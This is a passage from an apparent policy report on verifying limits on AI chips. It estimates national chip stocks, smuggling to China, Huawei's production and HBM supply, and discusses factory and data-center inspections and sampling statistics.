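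Figures can differ even for companies that are open about their chip purchases. In January 2024, Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 Nvidia Hopper chips that year, a generation that includes the H100 and H200. Omdia, a market research firm, later estimated that Meta bought 224,000. Meta never confirmed whether it met its goal.

CoreWeave's chips are much easier to count because the company disclosed its chip count and power capacity together. During 2024 its fleet grew from 53,000 to 250,000 GPUs and its capacity from 70 to 360 MW, which works out to 1.47 kW per added chip. Epoch AI's method for converting power into chips gives 1.45 kW for the same hardware. CoreWeave provides a better test of that method than most data centers do because neither of its figures depends on the method.

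Sales records also differ slightly from the number of chips running in data centers. Nvidia books revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the chips may not start working for months. Sales records also leave out unsold stock, and Nvidia's inventory was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

### Twenty million of what?

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data to report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips could be traced to an owning company. Of the rest, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese owners as a group and 3.36 million to "other" owners.

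The figures of 20 million chips worldwide and 1.12 million in China are almost certainly in H100-equivalents, although the unit is given as chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives Google about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies the same 20 million. The Chinese figure is also too low to be a count of physical chips, because H20 sales alone were 1.5 million. Those H20s are equivalent to only 224,000 H100s, which is well within the 1.12 million. A treaty that capped the number of chips would therefore need a separate count of physical chips, and China's would be well above 1.12 million.

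Epoch AI has not followed individual chips to their owners, and much of the 15.7 million counted as traced comes from multiplying Nvidia's sales by each customer's estimated share. The untraced 3.36 million are not necessarily hidden. Epoch AI thinks smaller cloud companies are probably the most important owners in that group, which also includes national AI projects and research laboratories. Still, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner, so a large undeclared facility could exist.

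The total is already out of date, since it seems to describe the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A more recent Epoch AI estimate is that the capacity sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If the total has grown at a rate between these two, it is now roughly 45 to 60 million.

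### What a customs code records

Customs authorities classify goods by international numerical codes. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* uses code 8542.31, for processors, and code 8471.80, for servers and related equipment, as proxies for trade in AI hardware. World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain* warns that such codes cannot separate GPUs and AI accelerators from ordinary chips and PCs.

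Total unit counts in customs data don't help to estimate the number of AI accelerators. *China claims chip exports nearly doubled to $177 billion* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese customs recorded $177 billion in chip exports for the first half of 2026, and that the average exported chip was worth about a dollar. That implies well over a hundred billion chips, and a few hundred thousand accelerators would be too few to notice in that total. The 96 percent rise in export value also doesn't mean that China exported twice as many chips, because memory prices had soared.

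Many chips never appear under a customs code for chips. According to AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), the United States must import about 15 percent of the world's chip production, but it reports only $40 billion of chip imports, or 3 percent of the world total. Most of the rest arrive inside finished products. AI chips usually travel in servers, so an analyst has to look for them in server trade records.

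Chip counts are hard to infer from server trade figures, as a 2025 shipment surge shows. According to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*, Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, has paid an average of about $34,000 per Nvidia GPU, including the server. If all the March exports to Malaysia were AI servers at that price, they contained about 55,000 chips, or about 28,000 if half the value was ordinary servers. Those 55,000 chips would amount to 55,000 H100-equivalents if they were H100s, or 140,000 if they were B200s.

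A shipment's average value per kilogram could suggest that it contained AI servers. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg and, at Megaspeed's average price, costs about $270,000, or $2,100 per kilogram. An ordinary server might weigh 30 kg and cost $12,000, or $400 per kilogram. Weight does little to distinguish H100 servers from H200 servers, however, because they weigh almost the same.

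Some countries' records of individual shipments include a written description of the goods, which occasionally names the chip. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) used such records to identify six shipments of A100s and H100s bound for two Chinese companies. The shipments were worth $642,060 in total, enough for perhaps 20 chips. Someone has to enter the description, and a careful smuggler would describe the chips as something else.

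### Comparing both ends of a shipment

Every legal shipment should appear twice, as one country's export and another's import. A large difference between the two suggests that somebody filed a false declaration.

Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025 in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At Megaspeed's average price, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 95,000 chips. Smugglers have good reason to deceive officials outside China but less reason to deceive Chinese officials, because selling these chips is not illegal in China.

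A gap can also have an innocent cause. Import values normally include freight and insurance, but these add only a few percent and could not explain a sixfold difference. Routing could explain more. China records imports by where they were made, so it may list a server assembled in Malaysia and sent through Singapore as an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia lists it as an export to Singapore. Hong Kong creates a similar problem because UN statistics treat it separately from the mainland, and a chip that passes through it counts as an export a second time.

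The main advantage of this method for a verifier is that the monitored state controls only its own trade records. If China stopped publishing its import figures, it still could not prevent Taiwan or Malaysia from publishing their export figures.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggled chips end up somewhere other than their recorded destination. If Nvidia sells servers to a company in Singapore that secretly sends them on to Shenzhen, Nvidia's revenue and the world total are still correct, but the chips are counted under the wrong owner. Epoch AI's figure of 1.12 million for China excludes smuggled chips. Most of these are probably counted under "other" owners, because smugglers seem to buy mainly through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies.

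CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* calls the diversion of chips to China "indisputable" but says its exact volume is unknown. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate, combining two calculations to put the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

- **Chips leaving legal channels.** Public allegations from 2024 and 2025 add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces this for false claims and for chips that never arrived, then divides by the share of smuggling that comes to light, which it puts at 10 to 80 percent with a median of 25. The result is about 530,000.
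- **Chips on sale in China.** For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It makes similar assumptions for 2025 and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The result is about 700,000.

The first calculation depends most on the detection rate, which is little better than a guess. Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may have little in common with chip smuggling. The two calculations also share some cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

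Published estimates of chip smuggling are not fully independent of each other. CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases to estimate that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk built on that model to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together, and Epoch AI adapted parts of it too. The estimates also use different units, which makes them easy to confuse. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips, which could be ChinaTalk's 452,000 H100-equivalents or Epoch AI's 466,000 physical chips.

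Court cases provide firmer evidence, but mostly for small quantities. The company Hao Global diverted 1,776 H100s that, according to a plea deal, are believed to have reached China. In the largest case, which is far less settled, American prosecutors in 2026 charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company. Epoch AI estimates that these contained about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. The indictment states that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and suggests that at least half of the total did.

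Sales records can expose a possible diversion of chips, as in the case of Megaspeed. Bloomberg reported that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Nobody has shown that these GPUs went to China, and the comparison was possible only because Nvidia could check the inventory.

Adding Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips raises China's total from 1.12 million to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents (range roughly 1.4 to 2.7 million), which would be about 9 percent of the world total. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a similar share, about 10 percent, from customs records and domestic production since 2022. The similarity is encouraging, but the two shares are only roughly comparable because the customs estimate counts chips by where they ended up rather than who owns them, and it includes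 more recent months.

China's official total for computing power may also be close to Epoch AI's estimate with smuggling included, although China AI Dispatch's *The Dark Pool* argues that differences in method cannot explain the gap between the official total and Western estimates. *The Dark Pool* cites an official total of 1,882 exaflops, or 1.9 × 10^21 operations per second, which equals about 1.9 million H100s if the government counts 16-bit operations.

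### American permission and Chinese refusal

How many advanced chips China buys legally depends on US and Chinese rules, and both have changed repeatedly. The US began requiring licenses for the most advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. It restricted the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July, but China then restricted H20 imports.

The debate is now about the H200. The US now licenses its export to China, reportedly with a cap of 75,000 chips per customer, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, including the B200, remain barred. The US rule also prohibits sales to China that divert chips from American customers, but IFP, a think tank, points out that it gives no method for judging whether a sale does so.

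Beijing has let in only a small share of the H200s. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported in November that about 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong, according to two people familiar with the matter. Crawford's *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained roughly 10,000. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the stockpile equals more than half of the 1.12 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted for China. If Beijing approved the imports, all of the stored chips could reach the mainland within weeks.

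Neither government's rules stop Chinese companies from renting chips in other countries. American rules generally allow this without a cap, and cloud providers don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. Customs records can therefore help check a limit on the chips inside a country, but they are almost useless for checking a limit on the computing its companies use.

### Chips that cross no border

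A chip that Huawei designs, a Chinese factory makes and a Chinese company installs never appears in customs records or in an American company's revenue. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence* estimates that domestic chips made up 41 percent of the AI-server chips shipped in China in 2025. WireScreen sells supply-chain data, and it counts smuggled chips in the other 59 percent, so the accuracy of its figure depends on its estimate of smuggling. Epoch AI's ownership data also indicate a large domestic share, with Huawei overtaking Nvidia by early 2026 as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed.

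Estimates of Huawei's output differ widely. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026. Cottier and Bye's study of the Horinger data center implies faster growth than Kessler expected. If the center's 105,000 910Cs were 11 percent of all those sold early enough to be installed by August 2026, Huawei had sold about 950,000. Part of the difference may arise because Huawei has also used silicon made by TSMC in Taiwan, which a count of Chinese production would miss.

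Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. WireScreen puts Nvidia's revenue from data center computing at about $60 billion in the quarter ending in April. At an assumed $40,000 per B200, that is 1.5 million chips a quarter, or about 15 million H100-equivalents a year. Four percent of that is 600,000 H100-equivalents, equal to about 780,000 910Cs or 1.3 million of the slower 950DTs. The plan Bloomberg reported comes to about 460,000 H100-equivalents. The estimates for 2026 therefore differ by a factor of about 1.3 in computing capacity but by a factor of up to two in the number of chips.

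Epoch AI's Chinese total may be too low, because its description mentions Huawei, Nvidia and AMD but not smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon.

The domestic share for 2026 could still be above or below half. If Huawei makes 600,000 H100-equivalents, smugglers bring in 480,000 (Epoch AI's estimate for 2025), and legal imports stay at 75,000, the domestic share would be 52 percent. If Beijing also admitted the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, the share would fall to 34 percent.

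#### How the error grows

Suppose an analyst knows China's legal imports to within 10 percent and the number of smuggled chips to within 60 percent. The remaining part is domestic output, which might be known to within 40 percent, or 20 percent with good evidence from factories. These figures are illustrative. If the errors are independent, the analyst multiplies each by its share of the total, squares the results, adds them and takes the square root. For a mix of 30 percent legal imports, 30 percent smuggled chips and 40 percent domestic chips, with domestic output known to within 40 percent:

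√((0.3 × 10)² + (0.3 × 60)² + (0.4 × 40)²) ≈ 24 percent

| Legal imports | Smuggled | Domestic | Total error, domestic output known to 40% | Total error, domestic output known to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| 30% | 30% | 40% | 24% | 20% |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 33% | 17% |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 40% | 20% |

Replacing legal imports with domestic chips makes the total much less certain, but replacing smuggled chips with them may not. If outsiders could estimate Chinese output to within 20 percent, a fully domestic supply would be no harder to count than the mix in the second row.

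Even the smaller errors are large compared with the limits in recent proposals. If China had 2 million H100-equivalents, a 24 percent error would be 480,000 of them, enough to perform 10^27 FLOP of training in about two months at 40 percent utilization.

### Evidence that survives

Chinese public institutions buy equipment through tenders, and the results often name the model and price, which customs codes don't. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were bundled into much larger contracts. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* describes an October 2026 university procurement result that listed two H200s at 437,350 yuan each, or a little over $60,000.

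Tenders can prove that a type of chip is in China, but they are weak evidence of quantity. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in about 280,000 chips in 2025, so the 56 chips would be about 1 in 2,500 of those smuggled in half a year. Private companies, which buy most of the chips, don't have to publish tenders, and Beijing could tell universities to stop publishing theirs.

Company accounts cover larger purchases. *China AI Firm Discloses $92 Million of Banned Nvidia Chip Servers* (Lin and Hawkins, 2026) reports a disclosure to Beijing that probably represents 2,000 to 3,000 chips. Accounts can also help estimate domestic production. Cambricon is listed in Shanghai and has to publish its revenue, so an analyst could estimate its shipments in the same way as Nvidia's. This works worst for Huawei, the most important domestic producer, because it is privately owned and doesn't report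 its Ascend sales separately.

Records of the imports China still needs to make its own chips may be the most useful trade evidence. Chipmaking machines have their own customs heading, come from a few suppliers and can cost tens of millions of dollars each, so a shipment is much easier to identify than a box of GPUs. ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan also report how much they sell to China. Imported memory could be just as informative, since Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028 without it. These records would still be available if China stopped publishing trade statistics. But they show only what a factory could make, and the same machines can also make phone chips, so an analyst still has to estimate how many working accelerators the factory produces.

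## Checking die area and memory through factories and chip teardowns

Die area and memory are fixed for a given chip model. Every Ascend 910C has 128 GB of HBM and two logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) of about 665 square millimetres each. A country with 100,000 of these chips has about 133 square metres of logic silicon and 12,800 terabytes of HBM. To check a national total, a verifier has to measure one chip of each model and then count either the chips or the wafers and memory stacks that went into them. The counting is much harder than the measuring, which one good laboratory can do.

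### Opening a chip

Technicians open an accelerator by removing its lid and dissolving or grinding away the material around the silicon. They can then measure each die under a microscope and count the memory stacks beside it. Stacks with different numbers of layers can look much the same from above, so technicians may also have to cut through one to count its layers. For example, Epoch AI thinks that the 96 GB and 144 GB versions of Huawei's Ascend 950DT both have four stacks, with 8 layers per stack in the 96 GB version and 12 in the 144 GB version.

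A teardown destroys the chip. If 1 percent of a country's chips had more memory than declared, inspectors would have to check about 300 at random for a 95 percent chance of finding one. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000, so tearing down 300 of them would destroy about $6 million of hardware. Inspectors could instead X-ray the chips without destroying them. Silicon is nearly transparent to X-rays, but solder and copper are not, so an image shows the grid of connections under each die, and a three-dimensional scan can show the layers in a memory stack. High doses can damage memory, so owners would probably insist on a dose limit.

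X-rays are less useful for identifying who made the silicon, because ordinary X-ray equipment cannot resolve the finest wires. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone processor made by SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, and found that its most closely spaced wires repeat every 32.5 nanometres (*Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*). Measurements like this help identify the manufacturing process, and often the factory.

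The best-known teardown of a Chinese accelerator is of the 910C. TechInsights (2025), a Canadian chip analysis company, announced in August 2025 that it had completed its first examination. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported the main findings in October. In several samples, the logic dies came from TSMC in Taiwan. The chips also contained parts from the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix, and the HBM was an older type.

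*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. Each 910C uses two dies, so these could supply up to 1.45 million 910Cs, though Huawei used some of them in the older 910B. The teardown can't show how many 910Cs contain TSMC dies, because SMIC also makes dies for that model and a few samples are weak evidence of each manufacturer's share.

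### From wafers to accelerators

A chip factory processes silicon in round wafers, usually 300 millimetres across, and cuts each one into dies. Wafer starts are the number of wafers that enter production in a month. The number of finished accelerators follows from them:

Accelerators = wafer starts × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per accelerator

Die yield is the share of dies that work. Packaging yield is the share of accelerators that still work after the factory joins the logic dies to memory.

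Suppose SMIC starts 5,000 wafers a month for the Ascend 950, which has two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each. About 140 dies fit on a wafer, so SMIC makes about 700,000 a month, including defective ones. Suppose also that packaging yield is 80 percent, the figure Epoch AI uses for earlier Ascends.

| Die yield | Working dies per month | Accelerators per month | Logic silicon in them |
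|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 140,000 | 56,000 | 45 m² |
| 35% | 245,000 | 98,000 | 78 m² |
| 60% | 420,000 | 168,000 | 134 m² |

The same wafers could thus become 0.7 million accelerators a year or 2 million. Outsiders rarely know the yield, which chipmakers guard closely.

They can estimate the yield from the size of the die. If defects are scattered evenly over a wafer and any defect ruins a die, yield = e^(−defect density × die area), so yield falls quickly as dies get larger. In Epoch AI's illustration, a 137-square-millimetre phone processor has a yield of 70 percent, while an 800-square-millimetre die with the same defect density would have a yield of only 12 percent. By the same formula, the 950's dies would have a yield of 35 percent and the 910C's 18 percent. The 5,000 wafers would then make 98,000 Ascend 950s or 29,000 910Cs, and the 910Cs would contain half as much working silicon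 in total. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei moved to smaller dies.

The 70 percent is an assumption, and the formula is probably too pessimistic for accelerators, because a designer can switch off a faulty core and sell the rest of the chip. That may be why the 950DT comes in versions with different numbers of working cores. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argued in March that SMIC's newest process, N+3, would not be viable for such chips because yields would be too low. But according to Epoch AI, the 950's dies use N+3, and a version of the chip was already in mass production. Yields may well be poor, but they evidently have not kept Huawei from producing the chip.

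An outsider may not know the number of wafers either. Patel and colleagues conservatively forecast that SMIC could start 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, but the same production lines also make phone processors. If the Ascend 950 gets between 5,000 and 20,000 of those wafers and the yield is between 20 and 60 percent, the estimate ranges twelvefold, from 56,000 to 672,000 accelerators a month.

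### What satellites and tool purchases show about a factory

Chip factories are easy to spot because they need very large clean rooms, gas tanks, water treatment and a substation. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could build a factory for frontier AI chips in secret today, because it would be too big and complex.

In May 2025 the Financial Times used satellite images to report on three chip factories in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Building an 'AI Supply Chain' in Shenzhen with Equipment, Design, and Production*, the newspaper compared images from 2022 and April 2025 that showed how fast the site had grown. Two of the three plants nominally belonged to other companies, a toolmaker and a state-owned memory firm. OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei’s advanced chip production line in China* attributes the finding that Huawei was behind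 all three to people familiar with the matter and to reporters' visits near the sites. The buildings' distinctive shared style is suggestive but hardly proves ownership.

The images apparently didn't settle whether the factories were operating. The Asia Business Daily described all three as under construction, while heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*, also relying on the Financial Times, reported that Huawei's own plant had started up. A finished building may also be partly empty. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026* describes a Chinese memory complex with clean rooms for 120,000 wafers a month, but only the first half was due to receive machines by the end of 2026. Floor area therefore gives an upper limit on wafer starts, and a photograph of the roof can't show which product a factory is making or at what yield.

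Purchases of chipmaking equipment track real capacity more closely. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on such equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. TechInsights' *Equipment Import Growth Slows but Concentrates in Major Fab Locations* (2026) reports that Chinese imports of the equipment are increasingly concentrated in Shanghai, Guangdong and Beijing, so import records indicate roughly where production is growing.

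An analyst can't tell from tool purchases when a factory will use the tools, because Chinese chipmakers have stockpiled years' worth of them ahead of export controls. Purchases also aren't a reliable guide to which chips the factory will make. Some SMIC plants can legally buy ASML's NXT:1980, a machine that prints circuit patterns for both older and advanced chips. Advanced chips need more passes through the machine, so an analyst who knows how many machines a factory has can at least calculate the maximum number of advanced wafers it could make.

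Sales of packaging tools may be more specific evidence. The Dutch company Besi is the leading maker of one kind of machine for stacking dies. Epoch AI notes that China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. But these machines can stack phone chips as well as accelerators. Foreign companies' accounts will also become less informative as China replaces imported tools with its own. The Chinese toolmaker Naura unveiled a competing machine in March 2026.

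### High-bandwidth memory as a chokepoint

A factory can't finish an accelerator without memory. Patel and colleagues judged in 2025 that Huawei had access to plenty of logic dies but was short of HBM. In that situation, counting memory stacks gives a tighter upper limit on the number of finished chips than counting logic wafers.

HBM also comes almost entirely from three companies. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50 percent of world HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and the American company Micron 18 percent (the shares are rounded). An agreement could require these companies to report every stack they sell, which would cover nearly all accelerators outside China.

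China's stockpile shows how such a chokepoint can fail. The United States announced controls on HBM exports on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance from 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, and that China collected 13 million in all. At eight stacks per chip, that is enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. A treaty that capped memory would give both sides the same reason to stockpile between its signing and the date it took effect.

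Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips this year, and groups them by memory source.

| Chip | Memory | Estimated number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

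Only 16 percent of these chips would use Chinese HBM, so without other memory Huawei could make less than a sixth as many accelerators.

The first row is a problem for any agreement that limits HBM. The 950PR has 128 GB of memory, as much as the 910C, but it moves data half as fast and apparently has no HBM. If so, a cap on HBM would miss half of Huawei's output. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 unless it got more foreign HBM, partly because they considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models. Huawei seems to have got around this by designing the 950PR for the stage of running a model that depends least on memory speed. Epoch AI's evidence that the chip lacks HBM includes a purported photograph in which the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM. A teardown could confirm which type of memory the chip uses.

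Epoch AI acknowledges that its smuggling figures are the weakest. It assumed that the excess revenue of two Samsung distributors suspected of smuggling came from illicit sales, and converted it into memory at $15 per gigabyte. Reuters reports that HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price. If the true price was $45, the same revenue would represent a third as much memory.

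Chinese HBM production is at an early stage. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has sent samples of HBM3E, an advanced generation of HBM, to several Chinese chip designers. On 28 October Reuters reported that CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months, although The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* had already reported production in small quantities. Reuters' sources put the yield at 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix, and one said the chips performed more like the previous generation.

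The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is sensitive to timing as well as yield. It relies on a forecast that CXMT would increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026. Epoch AI assumes CXMT reaches the higher figure only at the end of 2026, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished accelerator. Together, these assumptions cut the estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

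HBM will probably be a weaker chokepoint in a few years. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese factories, but expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. If CXMT raised its yield to SK Hynix's level, it would get 2.3 to 3.5 times as many good chips from the same wafers, and satellite images wouldn't show the increase because it would require no new buildings. CXMT could also convert ordinary memory lines to HBM. The 30,000 wafers are only about 9 percent of the 350,000 a month that Tom's Hardware expects it to reach by the end of 2026. For the conversion, CXMT would need extra machines to drill connections through the memory dies and stack them, and foreign suppliers might have records of those sales.

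### What factory inspectors could add

Inspectors inside chip factories could replace most of these guesses with counts. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, of which six would track chip production but only three include factory inspections.

Inspectors at the wafer plant could compare the factory's production records with the number of wafers started. They would also need the test results, because a factory could cheat by recording good dies as defective. In the example of 5,000 wafers a month, misreporting one die in twenty this way would free 35,000 dies, enough for 14,000 undeclared accelerators. Inspectors could deter this by retesting a sample of the rejects and watching the factory destroy the rest.

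The packaging plant may be the best place to count logic dies and memory stacks, because they are joined there. Inspectors can check that the numbers going in match the accelerators and scrap coming out. They would not need to estimate die yield, since only dies selected for packaging reach the plant. It is also a natural place to give each accelerator a serial number, ideally one stored in the silicon as well as printed on the lid. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory if verifiers cannot track its chips to a monitored data center.

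One objection to factory inspections is that they would expose some of a state's most sensitive plants. SMIC's engineers, for example, have spent years learning to make advanced chips with older machines, and American officials would like to know how. An inspector might also recognize a machine that reached China illegally, or learn which foreign chemical the factory most depends on. The United States could then use that information to tighten its export controls.

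In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) is fairly optimistic that states can manage such concerns. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they based their nuclear weapons, and nearly all states have disclosed their nuclear energy facilities. Inspections also became more intrusive in steps, covering research reactors first and later all of a state's nuclear facilities. But Baker was writing mainly about data centers and mechanisms built into chips, and concedes that states might accept less of a burden from verification for AI than for nuclear weapons. A chip factory seems harder to open to inspectors than a missile base, because much of its value lies in methods that they might see.

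A compromise would be to station inspectors only at the factory's exits. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, American inspectors monitored the exits of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and could X-ray some of the containers that left it, without watching workers build the missiles. Inspectors at a packaging plant could similarly count and scan finished accelerators as they left, while learning little about how SMIC makes its dies. But accelerators are much easier to smuggle out than missiles, so the inspectors would have to conduct searches at every exit and probably check the incoming dies and memory too.

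The burden would also fall unevenly. China would have to admit inspectors to factories on its own territory, whereas most of the chips in American data centers come from TSMC in Taiwan and most of their memory comes from South Korea. The United States could not open those plants to inspectors by itself, and China might object to any arrangement that treated Taiwan as a separate party. Production records also would not cover accelerators already in use. For those, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests having states declare their chips and letting inspectors check the declarations.

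## Counting chips by on-site inspection

Inspectors would have to go into the data centers to count the chips already in use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has checked states' declared stocks of uranium and plutonium for about fifty years, and Baker works out how its methods could apply to AI chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a similar visit that would let American officials check whether exported chips are still where the buyer said they would be.

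### The declaration and the building

The host state first lists every chip by building, rack, server, model and serial number, then reports every move. Baker points out that such a list is useful even if it is false, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove. A rival would have to visit most of a state's data centers to refute a false national total, but one visit may be enough if the state has declared which chip is in which rack. Baker would also require each site to keep new chips for a minimum period, since otherwise the host could explain any missing chip by saying it had just been moved.

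Inspectors next compare the building with its floor plans. The IAEA does this during and after construction, using simple length measurements, satellite images and sometimes equipment that can detect underground rooms. In a data center, inspectors could add up the lengths of the rooms, compare the total with the length of the outside wall, and follow any power cable or coolant pipe that leaves the mapped area. They should also check neighboring buildings, because before 1991 Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons program in buildings next to the ones the IAEA was inspecting.

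One building at Stargate Abilene has about 50,000 B200s. If they are in Nvidia's 72-chip cabinets, two inspectors could count the roughly 700 cabinets in a morning. But they couldn't tell from the aisle whether a full cabinet contained working B200s.

The Supermicro smuggling case shows why inspectors who count chips need to check that the servers are real. In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that the defendants staged thousands of non-working replica servers after the real ones had gone to China. They allegedly used some of the replicas for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025 and again for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce. Before the inspection, surveillance cameras recorded two men using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers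 onto the replicas. One of the two, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The company's co-founder denies the charges, Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*.

Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should examine labels for tampering and confirm that the equipment works. They also recommend checking the identity of the inspectors' escorts, because one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. The dummy servers were in a warehouse, where an inspector would not expect servers to be switched on. A dummy would be easier to notice in a working data center because it would do no computing.

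### How many chips to check

Inspectors can't open every server, so they choose some at random. Suppose that a fraction f of the units is false, meaning that they aren't the chips the host declared. One random check misses the falsification with probability 1 − f, and n independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − f)^n. Therefore:

Probability of finding at least one false unit = 1 − (1 − f)^n

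If 1 percent of units are false, the probability that 300 checks all miss them is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so the inspectors have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The formula doesn't include the total number of chips, so 300 checks work as well for a country with 2 million chips as for a building with 50,000.

But 1 percent of the building is 500 chips, while 1 percent of the country is 20,000. If those 20,000 chips were H100s, they could perform 10^24 FLOP of training in about a day and a half at 40 percent utilization. The parties to an agreement are more likely to care about a fixed number of missing chips than a fixed share, in which case the total number of chips matters a great deal.

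| Chips in the declaration | False chips | Share | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 500 | 1% | 300 |
| 2 million | 20,000 | 1% | 300 |
| 2 million | 1,000 | 0.05% | 6,000 |
| 50 million | 10,000 | 0.02% | 15,000 |
| 50 million | 1,000 | 0.002% | 150,000 |

Baker did this calculation for a deliberately extreme case, a world with 2.5 billion AI chips in which 10,000 to 100,000 of them would be enough for a serious violation. A 90 percent chance of detection would take 58,000 to 580,000 checks a year. By his rough estimate, the IAEA already examines 165,000 seals and other items a year, so even the higher figure is only about 3.5 times that number.

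The disruption from inspections seems tolerable. Baker assumes that examining one chip takes 100 out of use for a day. At a site with 100,000 chips, 300 checks would then take up less than 0.1 percent of a year's computing.

#### What the formula assumes

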